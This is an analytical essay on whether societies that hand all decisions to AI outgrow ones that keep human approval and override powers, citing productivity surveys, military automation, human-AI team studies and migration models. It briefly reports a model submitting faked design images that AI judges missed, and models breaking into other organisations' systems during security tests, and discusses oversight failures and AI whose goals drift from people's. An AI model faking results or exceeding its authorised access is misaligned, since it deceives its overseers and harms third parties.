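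*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on productivity over the past three years. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, who were more positive. However, the measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived, and most came from new products and higher demand rather than from lower costs.

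Studies that compare adopters with other firms disagree. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies with deeper adoption do not consistently have higher revenue per employee. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) estimated that adoption raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% on average. To reduce the bias from better firms adopting first, they used the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt. If the 4% gain arrived over four years, adopters' productivity would grow about one percentage point a year faster than other firms' during that period, and the difference in growth would then end.

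### From faster tasks to national output

Gains on particular tasks are much larger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30% in customer support and software development, but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy.

Both findings can be true. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI made them 30% more productive during those hours, their weekly output would rise by about 1.1%.

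The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same reasoning to the whole American economy in 2024. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on that work:

4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%

This is the total gain for the decade, or about 0.07 points a year. He lowered the total to 0.55% because some tasks would be hard for AI to learn. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula. Their central estimate was 0.68 points a year, about ten times his, because they assumed that AI would affect more tasks and that automating them would more often be worthwhile. According to IPE, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates an even larger gain of 1 to 1.25 extra points a year for the US and the UK.

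These forecasts depend on which tasks AI can do, and that has changed quickly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, though he still thought firms were slow to adopt them in production. Firms also have to reorganise to benefit from AI. For example, a port that clears a container in a minute gains little if the lorry still comes the next morning.

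Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI may raise the level of productivity, but that its effect on growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that level. If delegation made Avel 10% more productive over five years, Avel would grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than Boren during that time. It would then stay richer but no longer grow faster. A lasting growth advantage requires AI that keeps improving in ways that only delegating societies can exploit.

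### AI working alone

People can gain a lot from using AI without handing decisions to it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, ran a pilot study called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. They were randomly given either a newer or an older model to help them. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

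Handing a decision entirely to AI helps if keeping people involved would make the results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. All of the experiments predate current models, and adding a person will make the results worse more often if AI overtakes people at more tasks, as Hendrycks expects.

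It is hard to judge from tests how far that has gone. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and are doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that can be checked. METR's explanation of the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that most jobs are messier than these tasks, and that the human testers knew less about each task than an employee would.

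AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

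A 50% success rate can be very useful to someone who checks the results and throws away the failures, but it is much less useful for delegation. If a job needs five such tasks in a row and nobody checks any of them, it will succeed only about 3% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scores are rising so fast that conclusions based on what AI could not do last year may no longer hold.

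When AI judges were tried in place of the index's human judges, they overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold. In one project, that model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D design, and a judge could detect the fakery only by opening the design. A company that let AI both do the work and decide whether to accept it might have paid for that work.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models scored 65% in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

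Few trials have put AI in charge of a business, and those have been small. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped, among other things. Adding an AI manager helped less, since it approved most requests for lenient treatment. These models are now well out of date, and customers in an office shop enjoy fooling the AI. No comparable trial has measured the profits of similar firms with and without human managers, which would be better evidence of what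 a society gains.

AI companies themselves still use AI more than they let it make important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks lasting several days, while people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system.

### What approval might cost

A rough calculation can separate the two gains. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home. Suppose AI learns to do all of that work within ten years, and the economy needs remote work in a fixed proportion to the other 63%. In Avel, people leave the remote jobs for the rest, so the same population produces 1/0.63, or 1.59, times as much. That adds 4.6 percentage points a year to Avel's growth.

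Boren uses the same AI, but its people check and approve the work. If approval takes a share c of the time the work used to take, Boren's output rises by a factor of 1/(0.63 + 0.37c). The last column of the table is the growth advantage of delegation.

| Time to approve, as a share of the time the work once took | Added to Avel's yearly growth | Added to Boren's yearly growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
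| 10% | 4.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 4.6 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 100% | 4.6 points | 0 | 4.6 points |

Boren can get most of the gain if checking is quick. The remote-work index suggests that checking can be slow, because someone has to open the file and look for faked results. But Boren could check only a sample, or approve only the largest decisions. The calculation leaves out the value of Boren's people catching errors, and it leaves out robots, which would extend automation to physical work. It also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs, which may take years.

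### War

Speed could matter more in war than in business, but the public evidence is thin and mostly concerns single engagements.

In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held simulated dogfights in which a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, and it made head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because of the collision risk. DARPA later had AI fly a real fighter against a piloted one, with safety pilots on board, but did not publish who won.

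The war in Ukraine provides better evidence because the enemy is real. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres. Software can fly that final stretch after the pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. These figures are estimates from people involved in the war, not results of a controlled trial, and jamming accounts for much of the difference. Still, a fivefold gain is far larger than any in the civilian productivity data.

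In this case the pilot gives up steering, but a person still decides whether to attack. Large savings are also possible without any delegation. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how an American army corps, with officers still approving the targets, used the targeting system Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

Missile defence is the clearest case for removing human approval, but it also has the best-known failures. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised how automatically the system operated and how readily its crews had been trained to trust it.

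Winning engagements is hard to convert into yearly growth, but one way is to count the military spending it saves. The world spent about 2.5% of its output on the military in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If Avel spent the same share and delegation let it buy the same protection for half the price, it would free about 1.25% of output, which adds only 0.12 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. The main military advantage is not losing a war, which peacetime growth figures leave out.

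### Administrative decisions

Governments make millions of small decisions whose quality can be measured afterwards. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of about 750,000 cases to study which defendants New York judges released before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in misconduct, which they measured mainly by missed court dates. The estimate comes from a simulation on past cases, so it leaves out anything that might change if a court adopted the algorithm.

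Many courts already give judges an algorithm's recommendation and allow them to overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. On this measure, letting the algorithm decide would improve the average decision, but a court that could identify the judges who beat the algorithm would do better still by letting only them overrule it.

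When a machine makes the decisions, a single error can also affect far more people. From 2015 the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts automatically, by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. It unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, whereas a careless official could have wronged only hundreds. Modern AI might have noticed the mistake in this crude formula, but it could also apply a subtler one just as widely.

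Australia's Robodebt scheme caused great suffering, and families linked several suicides to it. Yet the sum involved was less than 0.1% of the country's yearly output. A failure can therefore be a scandal at home but barely affect how a country fares against its rivals. The savings from automating such decisions are also small relative to national output, and decisions about pensions and bail have little effect on growth whether people or AI make them.

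### Growth if AI does all the work

The largest estimates come from models in which AI can replace people in every kind of work. In ordinary economies, investment has diminishing returns because a worker can use only so many machines. If machines can do the work themselves, investment also adds workers.

Suppose an AI worker, with its share of buildings and power stations, costs $50,000, loses a fifth of its value each year and produces $50,000 of output a year. If Avel reinvests half of that output, its stock of machines grows by:

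0.5 × 50,000/50,000 − 0.2 = 0.30, or 30% a year

Output grows at the same rate as long as twice as many machines produce twice as much. Growth depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If the price were $100,000 instead, growth would be 5%, and at $150,000 Avel would have to invest more just to keep the machines it had.

Research could make growth faster still. More people produce more ideas, and for most of history the resulting technology allowed the population to grow further. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because a richer society could always build more of them. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) define "explosive" growth as about ten times the recent rate, or 30% a year, which would double an economy in just over two and a half years. They conclude that such growth is plausible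 if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. The obstacles they consider include regulation and physical limits on production.

The main economic objection concerns bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however much everything else improves. If a tenth of all work still requires people and nothing can replace it, output can rise at most tenfold, once everyone has moved into that tenth. Over 30 years, that is growth of 7.7% a year. If only a hundredth of the work requires people, the limit is a hundredfold, or about 15% a year. Bottlenecks can therefore prevent 30% annual growth while still allowing faster growth than any large country has sustained.

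AI research is the first place to look for these gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase.

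Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. He still finds a later shortage of computing power plausible and thinks an accelerating loop is far from inevitable. Doubling the pace of AI research is also different from doubling economic growth, since the economy also includes farms, hospitals and building sites.

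### Three growth advantages

No country has delegated enough decisions to AI for anyone to measure its growth advantage directly, so all three figures in the table are projections. Each compares Avel with Boren and assumes that Boren still uses AI.

| | Growth advantage | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 points a year | The 1.4% gain over three years that executives expect in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues | Projected; nine in ten of the same executives report no gain so far |
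| Middle | 2.6 points a year for ten years | Dingel and Neiman's estimate of remote work, with AI doing all of it and approval taking half the original time | Projected from a measured share of jobs |
| High | 27 points a year | Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% growth under full automation, minus 3% for Boren | Projected from theory |

The low figure overstates the advantage of letting AI decide, because it includes gains that firms could mostly get by using AI under human control. The true advantage today may be zero, or negative where unchecked errors do more harm than requiring approvals would.

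At the middle figure, Avel's economy would grow 29% relative to Boren's over a decade. This would require AI to get much better at work that is hard to check, which the Remote Labor Index suggests is happening, and Boren to remain slow at checking. If Boren's approvals took a tenth of the original time, the advantage would fall to 0.6 points, close to the low figure.

The high figure depends on approvals holding Boren to 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, while Avel's machines build more machines. That is plausible if a person must approve every shipment, design and payment. If Boren automated the same work and kept only a few rare decisions for people, it could grow almost as fast as Avel, and most of the 27-point gap would disappear.

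## Does handing over every decision beat handing over most of them?

A society can let AI make nearly all its decisions and still keep the power to overrule it, switch it off or change the laws it operates under. Even if competition rewards heavy delegation, it may not reward giving up these powers. Selection removes them only if giving them up brings a further advantage that outweighs the disasters people would have prevented with them.

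### The time that people take

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. Suppose people keep a share h of the time that decisions used to take, and AI does the rest s times faster. Decisions as a whole then speed up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The table uses s = 100. The last two columns give the growth advantage of a society that also hands over the remaining share, with the gain spread over ten years.

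| Share of decision time that people keep | Total speed-up | Growth advantage if only decisions limit output | Growth advantage if decisions take a tenth of production time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 times | 17.8 points | 0.05 points |
| 1% | 50 times | 6.9 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 0.9 points | 0.001 points |
| None | 100 times | – | – |

The third column is an upper limit because physical work, such as shipping goods and letting concrete set, also takes time. The fourth assumes that this work takes 90% of the time and gets no faster. Robots will probably speed it up, so the true figure may lie between the two columns. But once people keep only 0.1% of decision time, removing them adds less than a point a year in either column.

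As AI gets faster, a society that keeps the same share of decision time for people loses more of the possible speedup. If AI worked 10,000 times faster than people, a society that kept 0.1% of decision time for people would speed up 909 times, while one that kept none would speed up 10,000 times. Boren would therefore have to keep reducing people's share as AI improved.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, doubts that the share of decisions left to people can shrink gradually to nothing. In Liang's model, a fixed share of the decisions in any task is "novel", meaning that AI cannot predict what people want. People have to specify those decisions, check the work and correct mistakes, so a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows with the task.

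Small error rates also add up. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of a mistake between checks below 20%, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the person can check every 223 steps.

Liang presents this as a simplified model and says it would fail if software checked the results, AI learned what people want as it worked, or one high-level decision settled many lower ones. Liang expects high-level decisions to greatly reduce the effort required but not to stop it from growing. They may save governments more effort than Liang expects. A law on harbour fees covers ten thousand ships as easily as ten, so Boren's parliament need not meet more often when its port gets busier.

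Amdahl's formula also assumes that each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design in which AI makes drafting 20 times faster, but drafting had taken only a fifth of the total time, so the whole process becomes just 1.235 times faster. In real projects, however, reviewers can check one part while AI drafts the next, so a human decision causes delay only if other work has to wait for it.

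In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow steps "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after AI takes over the vast majority of these links. This is a strong reason to delegate a great deal, but a weaker reason to delegate the last few decisions, especially if they don't delay other work.

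### Which decisions are rare, and which must be fast?

Requiring human approval delays every decision, but a power to reverse decisions causes delay only when someone uses it. If a court in Boren can release a container that AI has seized, the port loses no time on the thousands of containers that never reach the court. Maximal delegation differs from ordinary delegation by removing people's power to reverse decisions, so it saves almost no time compared with a system in which AI acts at once and people can step in afterwards.

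Many of the highest-level decisions are also rare and slow by nature. A country may amend its constitution once in a decade, elect a government every four years and pass a budget every year, and its factories keep running while these decisions are made. Pension claims are far more common, but most can wait a day, so officials can check a sample. A cyberattack or a fraudulent payment may have to be blocked within seconds, which leaves no time for human approval, but people can still change the AI's rules later.

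Missile attacks are the hard case because they are rare and extremely urgent. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have only a few minutes to respond after officers confirm the warning. But people can make part of this decision in advance. Boren could let AI shoot down incoming missiles without asking, forbid it to launch missiles at another country, and allow the defence minister to withdraw the permission in peacetime. A rival that delegated more would gain an advantage over Boren only if retaliation also had to happen faster than people could order it.

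The power to reverse a decision is useful only if someone notices that something has gone wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three kinds of oversight. People who approve each decision have the most control, but they are slow and tend to start approving everything when the workload grows. People who watch for exceptions gradually stop paying attention. People who set objectives and review overall results can oversee any number of decisions, but they find out late when individuals are harmed. The book recommends combining all three, with approval for the decisions that matter most.

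*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, is more pessimistic. When AI takes over the analysis itself, checking it properly uses the time and expertise that AI was supposed to free. This is a serious objection to having people approve AI's routine work. It matters less for a power that a government uses once in ten years, although ministers who no longer understand the port's system may not know when to use it.

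### Can people set the goals and leave the rest to AI?

Boren's people might not need to do any of the work of competing. They could tell their AI to keep the country rich and safe, treat its neighbours decently and accept new instructions, then let it run everything else as Avel's AI does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the idea behind this the strategy-stealing assumption, after proofs in game theory that a player need not lose because she could use her opponent's winning strategy herself. The assumption is that whatever an AI system with other goals does to gain influence, people with equally capable AI and similar resources can do too, so they should keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

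If the assumption holds, handing over every decision has no advantage. Christiano himself has described many ways the assumption can fail. The most obvious is that Boren's AI may not pursue the goals people gave it. Making AI do so could also take a lot of resources, and Boren would then fall behind by the amount it used.

Even well-meaning AI may make plans that people cannot understand. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an incomprehensible argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently rule out a large range of what AI could do. A veto takes little time but can mean missing valuable opportunities. Boren could miss fewer of them if it judged plans by their results and rejected only those that would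 be hard to undo.

People also need food, homes and protection, and spending on these leaves less to invest. In the earlier example of AI workers that cost $50,000 each, an economy that reinvests half its output grows by 30% a year. If Boren does this and spends the other half on its people, while Avel's AI spends only a tenth on people and reinvests the rest, Avel grows by 70%. The 40-point advantage comes from neglecting people, not from making decisions faster. Avel's citizens would be unlikely to choose this, and Boren could match Avel's growth for a while by saving more. But if Avel had given up the power to correct its AI, and the AI's priorities then shifted away from people, competition would favour Avel.

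Giving up control can also help in a confrontation. Suppose Avel demands Boren's share of the strait, worth 5, and threatens a clash with a 20% chance of destroying both ports. Losing its port would cost Boren 100. If it resists and keeps its share whenever the port survives, it can expect:

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16

Boren gives way if it believes the threat, because giving way leaves it with 0 rather than −16. It has reason to doubt a threat that Avel's president can call off, because the clash could destroy Avel's port as well. If nobody in Avel can stop the AI, the threat is more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can strengthen their bargaining position by giving up their freedom to retreat.

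This advantage depends more directly than the other possible ones on the step being irreversible. It works only if Boren knows that nobody can intervene. If Boren then copies Avel, neither side can back down. Avel also needs to bind itself on only one decision, so it has no reason to give up the rest. In ordinary trade, governments have gained much of the same credibility by making central banks independent while keeping the power to change the law.

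### Do people improve AI's decisions?

Speed would not matter much if people substantially improved the decisions. Most experiments on this question test a person and an AI system on the same cases, separately and together. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when AI was better alone, but the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better.

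Two of the tasks show this. AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and read. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the AI tested is probably older than the best current systems.

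Medical trials fit this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* used a system that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 82% or 85% with this system, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of clinicians who worked with it. Good design closed most of the gap between clinicians using AI and AI alone, but adding clinicians still brought no measurable gain over AI alone.

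Other studies do find a gain. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people who could talk with GPT-4o did better than either, and improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. In a second set of data, people received advice from AI but could not discuss it. They gained only when the advice was right, and did worse than people without AI on every question where it was wrong. An official who sees only "approve" and a short explanation is closer to this second group.

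People can also help without having the final say. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI were the most accurate because people and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Hendrycks expects mixed groups to lose this advantage once AI is better than people at every kind of thinking. The models in this study were not that capable.

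Whether a person with a veto helps depends on how often AI is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let e be the share of AI's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that a person catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. If a missed error costs L and a wrongly overturned decision costs K, her veto helps when:

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × K

Suppose a person who can veto the AI's decisions catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, her veto helps even when a missed error and a wrong veto do equal harm. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a missed error has to do at least 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong veto. Better AI therefore makes the veto harder to justify for cargo, where either mistake causes a delay of perhaps a day. The veto can still be worth having for a missile launch,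 where a missed error could do thousands of times more harm than a mistaken refusal.

None of these experiments tests the power to change a government, repeal a law or switch off a system. Many also use questions with a known correct answer, such as a medical diagnosis. But whether Boren should spend its money on pensions or warships depends partly on what its people want. Even if AI predicted their preferences very well, that wouldn't settle whose preferences should count.

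### When does failure discourage delegation?

A society that gives AI the last word gains in ordinary years and risks a disaster that people could have stopped. Let a be the growth it gains in ordinary years, p the yearly chance of such a disaster and D the share of output that the disaster destroys. Its long-run growth advantage is then roughly:

a + p × ln(1 − D)

If a is 0.5 points and a disaster destroys 30% of output, the advantage disappears when p reaches 1.4% a year, or one disaster in about 70 years. Even at that rate, 87% of the societies that took the last step would have no disaster in their first decade. Rivals would see their faster growth and, because copying is quick, might take the same step before a disaster discouraged them, even though it brings no long-run advantage.

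Failure discourages a practice best when it comes early, when others can see it, and when it harms one society without destroying it. The Comet, the first jet airliner in service, began carrying passengers in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and the makers of later jets learned from it. Leaded petrol was much harder to stop. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, and the evidence that it harmed children's brains took decades to accumulate. Nearly all countries used it, so none fell far behind its rivals for doing so. Scientists and regulators ended its use in cars with little help from competition, and the last country stopped selling it only in 2021.

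AI incidents in 2026 had some features of both cases. Several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, so other developers could learn from the mistakes. One government learned of a breach of one of its data portals only months later. None of these incidents noticeably weakened a country against its rivals, so selection between societies had little to act on, though the incidents could lead people to write better rules.

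Jones argues that weak links can make AI's dangers arrive sooner than its benefits, because raising output requires improving nearly every link in a chain, while breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI system that was excellent only at hacking would do little for Avel's farms or building sites but could shut down its banks. Such failures would discourage societies from handing over their remaining decisions if they came while the gains were still small. But if every society had already adopted the same system, there would be none with a better arrangement left to copy.

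Jan Kulveit's essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* describes a belief that died out because of its consequences. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease that was already spreading made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year about 40,000 people had starved. Survivors had to ask the colonists for help.

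The Xhosa people outlived the belief, although Kulveit writes that it died with the community it destroyed. A reader of the essay pointed out that more than nine million Xhosa live in South Africa today. The belief probably disappeared because the promised event plainly failed to happen. A society can therefore correct a terrible mistake without dying out if its members can see the failure and still have the power to change course. Avel's people would have lost that power if they had delegated maximally, so they could not have learned from their own disaster, although Boren could.

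Kulveit mainly worries that disasters of this kind may stop removing the ideas that cause them. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading, but this does not protect a species that it infects only occasionally. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems could likewise survive while ruining people. Another reader objected that such ideas would be indifferent to people rather than hostile. But indifference would be enough to make disasters less effective at removing harmful ideas, since a society whose machines do most of the work could go on winning ships while its people went hungry.

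## Does migration slow or speed the spread of delegation?

If Avel's people went hungry while its machines prospered, many of them would try to move to Boren. Migration could therefore shrink a society that delegates badly and grow one that delegates well. But migrants bring their customs with them, and enough migration makes societies more alike, so competition has fewer differences to select among.

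### Movement that makes societies alike

Suppose people move at random and never change their customs. Let m be the share of each society's residents who have just arrived, p the share of residents who had some custom before the move, and p̄ the custom's average share across all societies. After the move, the custom's share is:

p′ = (1 − m)p + m p̄

Migration at rate m multiplies each society's distance from the average by 1 − m, so it multiplies F_ST (the share of variation that lies between societies) by (1 − m)². Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, simulated five societies that each began with a different custom. The differences vanished within 30 steps when 10% of people moved each step, and within 300 steps when 1% moved.

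*The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*, by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson (2003), uses a simulation of 128 groups to study how mixing between groups affects cooperation. The groups are made up of three kinds of people. Defectors never help their group, cooperators give up some of their own payoff to help it, and punishers do the same but also give up some to punish defectors. One group starts with only punishers and the rest with only defectors. In each round, people tend to copy someone they meet who does better, and 1% of these meetings are with members of another group.

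The groups then pair off, and each pair has a 1.5% chance of fighting. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a copy of it replaces the loser. On average, a group has a 0.75% chance of disappearing in each round. If a round is a year, about 17% of groups disappear per 25-year generation, close to the median rate in New Guinea.

Alex Mesoudi reran the simulation in an online tutorial, *Model 11*. These are the results for groups of 32:

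| Mixing between groups | Other conditions | Share of people who cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | As in the original | 70% |
| 5% | As in the original | 42% |
| 1% | Groups never fight | 16% |
| 1% | Nobody punishes | 10% |

Each figure comes from a single run and would differ somewhat in another, but the drop from 70% to 42% is large. With more mixing, people in cooperative groups more often meet successful defectors from other groups and copy them, so defection spreads faster than fights between groups can reverse it.

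The companies in Boren that still require human approval of large payments are like the cooperators, so more mixing would make it harder for them to keep doing so. Mixing hinders delegation mainly where delegation would help the country but harm the officials who have to adopt it.

People move between countries too slowly to have much of this effect. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the world had 304 million international migrants in mid-2024, 10.4% more than in 2020. The increase was about 7 million a year, or 0.09% of the world's population. If this were the whole flow, and no migrant ever adopted a local custom, F_ST would take about 400 years to fall by half. The true flow is larger, because some migrants return home or die and others replace them, but even if it were three times as large, F_ST would take about 130 years to halve.

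Migrants also tend to take on local attitudes. Mesoudi describes a study of 26 attitudes among immigrant families in the United States, on matters such as religion, family and government. Thirteen had moved at least halfway towards the local view by the second generation, and 23 had by the fourth. In his simulation, even a mild tendency to copy the local majority keeps F_ST at about 0.35 when 10% of people move in every step. He warns that nobody has measured whether migrants learn this way.

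A law works faster than this, because a company from Avel has to comply with Boren's rules from its first day there. Migration is therefore less likely than multinational companies or shared AI models to erase differences in who makes decisions.

### People choose where to live

Most migrants choose where to move. *Voting with Your Feet* (Boyd and Richerson, 2009) models two societies with different customs, each of which works best where it is common. In the model, people are more likely to move to the society where life is better, and once there they tend to copy whichever custom works best locally.

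The outcome depends on whether people adapt to local customs faster than newcomers arrive. If they do, both customs survive, and most people end up living under the one that makes a society attractive. Suppose that each year 3 in 1,000 of Avel's residents move to Boren, 1 in 1,000 of Boren's residents move to Avel, and all of them adopt local customs. The populations stop changing once Boren has three times as many people as Avel, because equal numbers then move each way, so Avel's customs never die out. If the two populations began equal, they would take about 170 years to get halfway to their final shares.

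If newcomers arrive faster than they adapt, one custom takes over both societies, and it may not be the more attractive one. Suppose Avel has nine million people, Boren has one million, and 1% of each population moves every year. After a year, newcomers make up about 8% of Boren's population but only 0.1% of Avel's. A small society can therefore lose the custom that attracted people to it.

Mesoudi's second model is an extreme case of this danger. A cooperative society takes in people from a much larger world where nobody cooperates, and the better it does, the more of them it attracts. If newcomers never adapt, cooperation disappears. It survives if people have a strong enough tendency to copy the majority, or if punishment makes cheating unprofitable and people notice that it does. Erten, van den Berg and Weissing, in *Acculturation orientations affect the evolution of a multicultural society*,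 add that immigrants who rarely meet residents will not adopt their culture, even when that culture would benefit them more.

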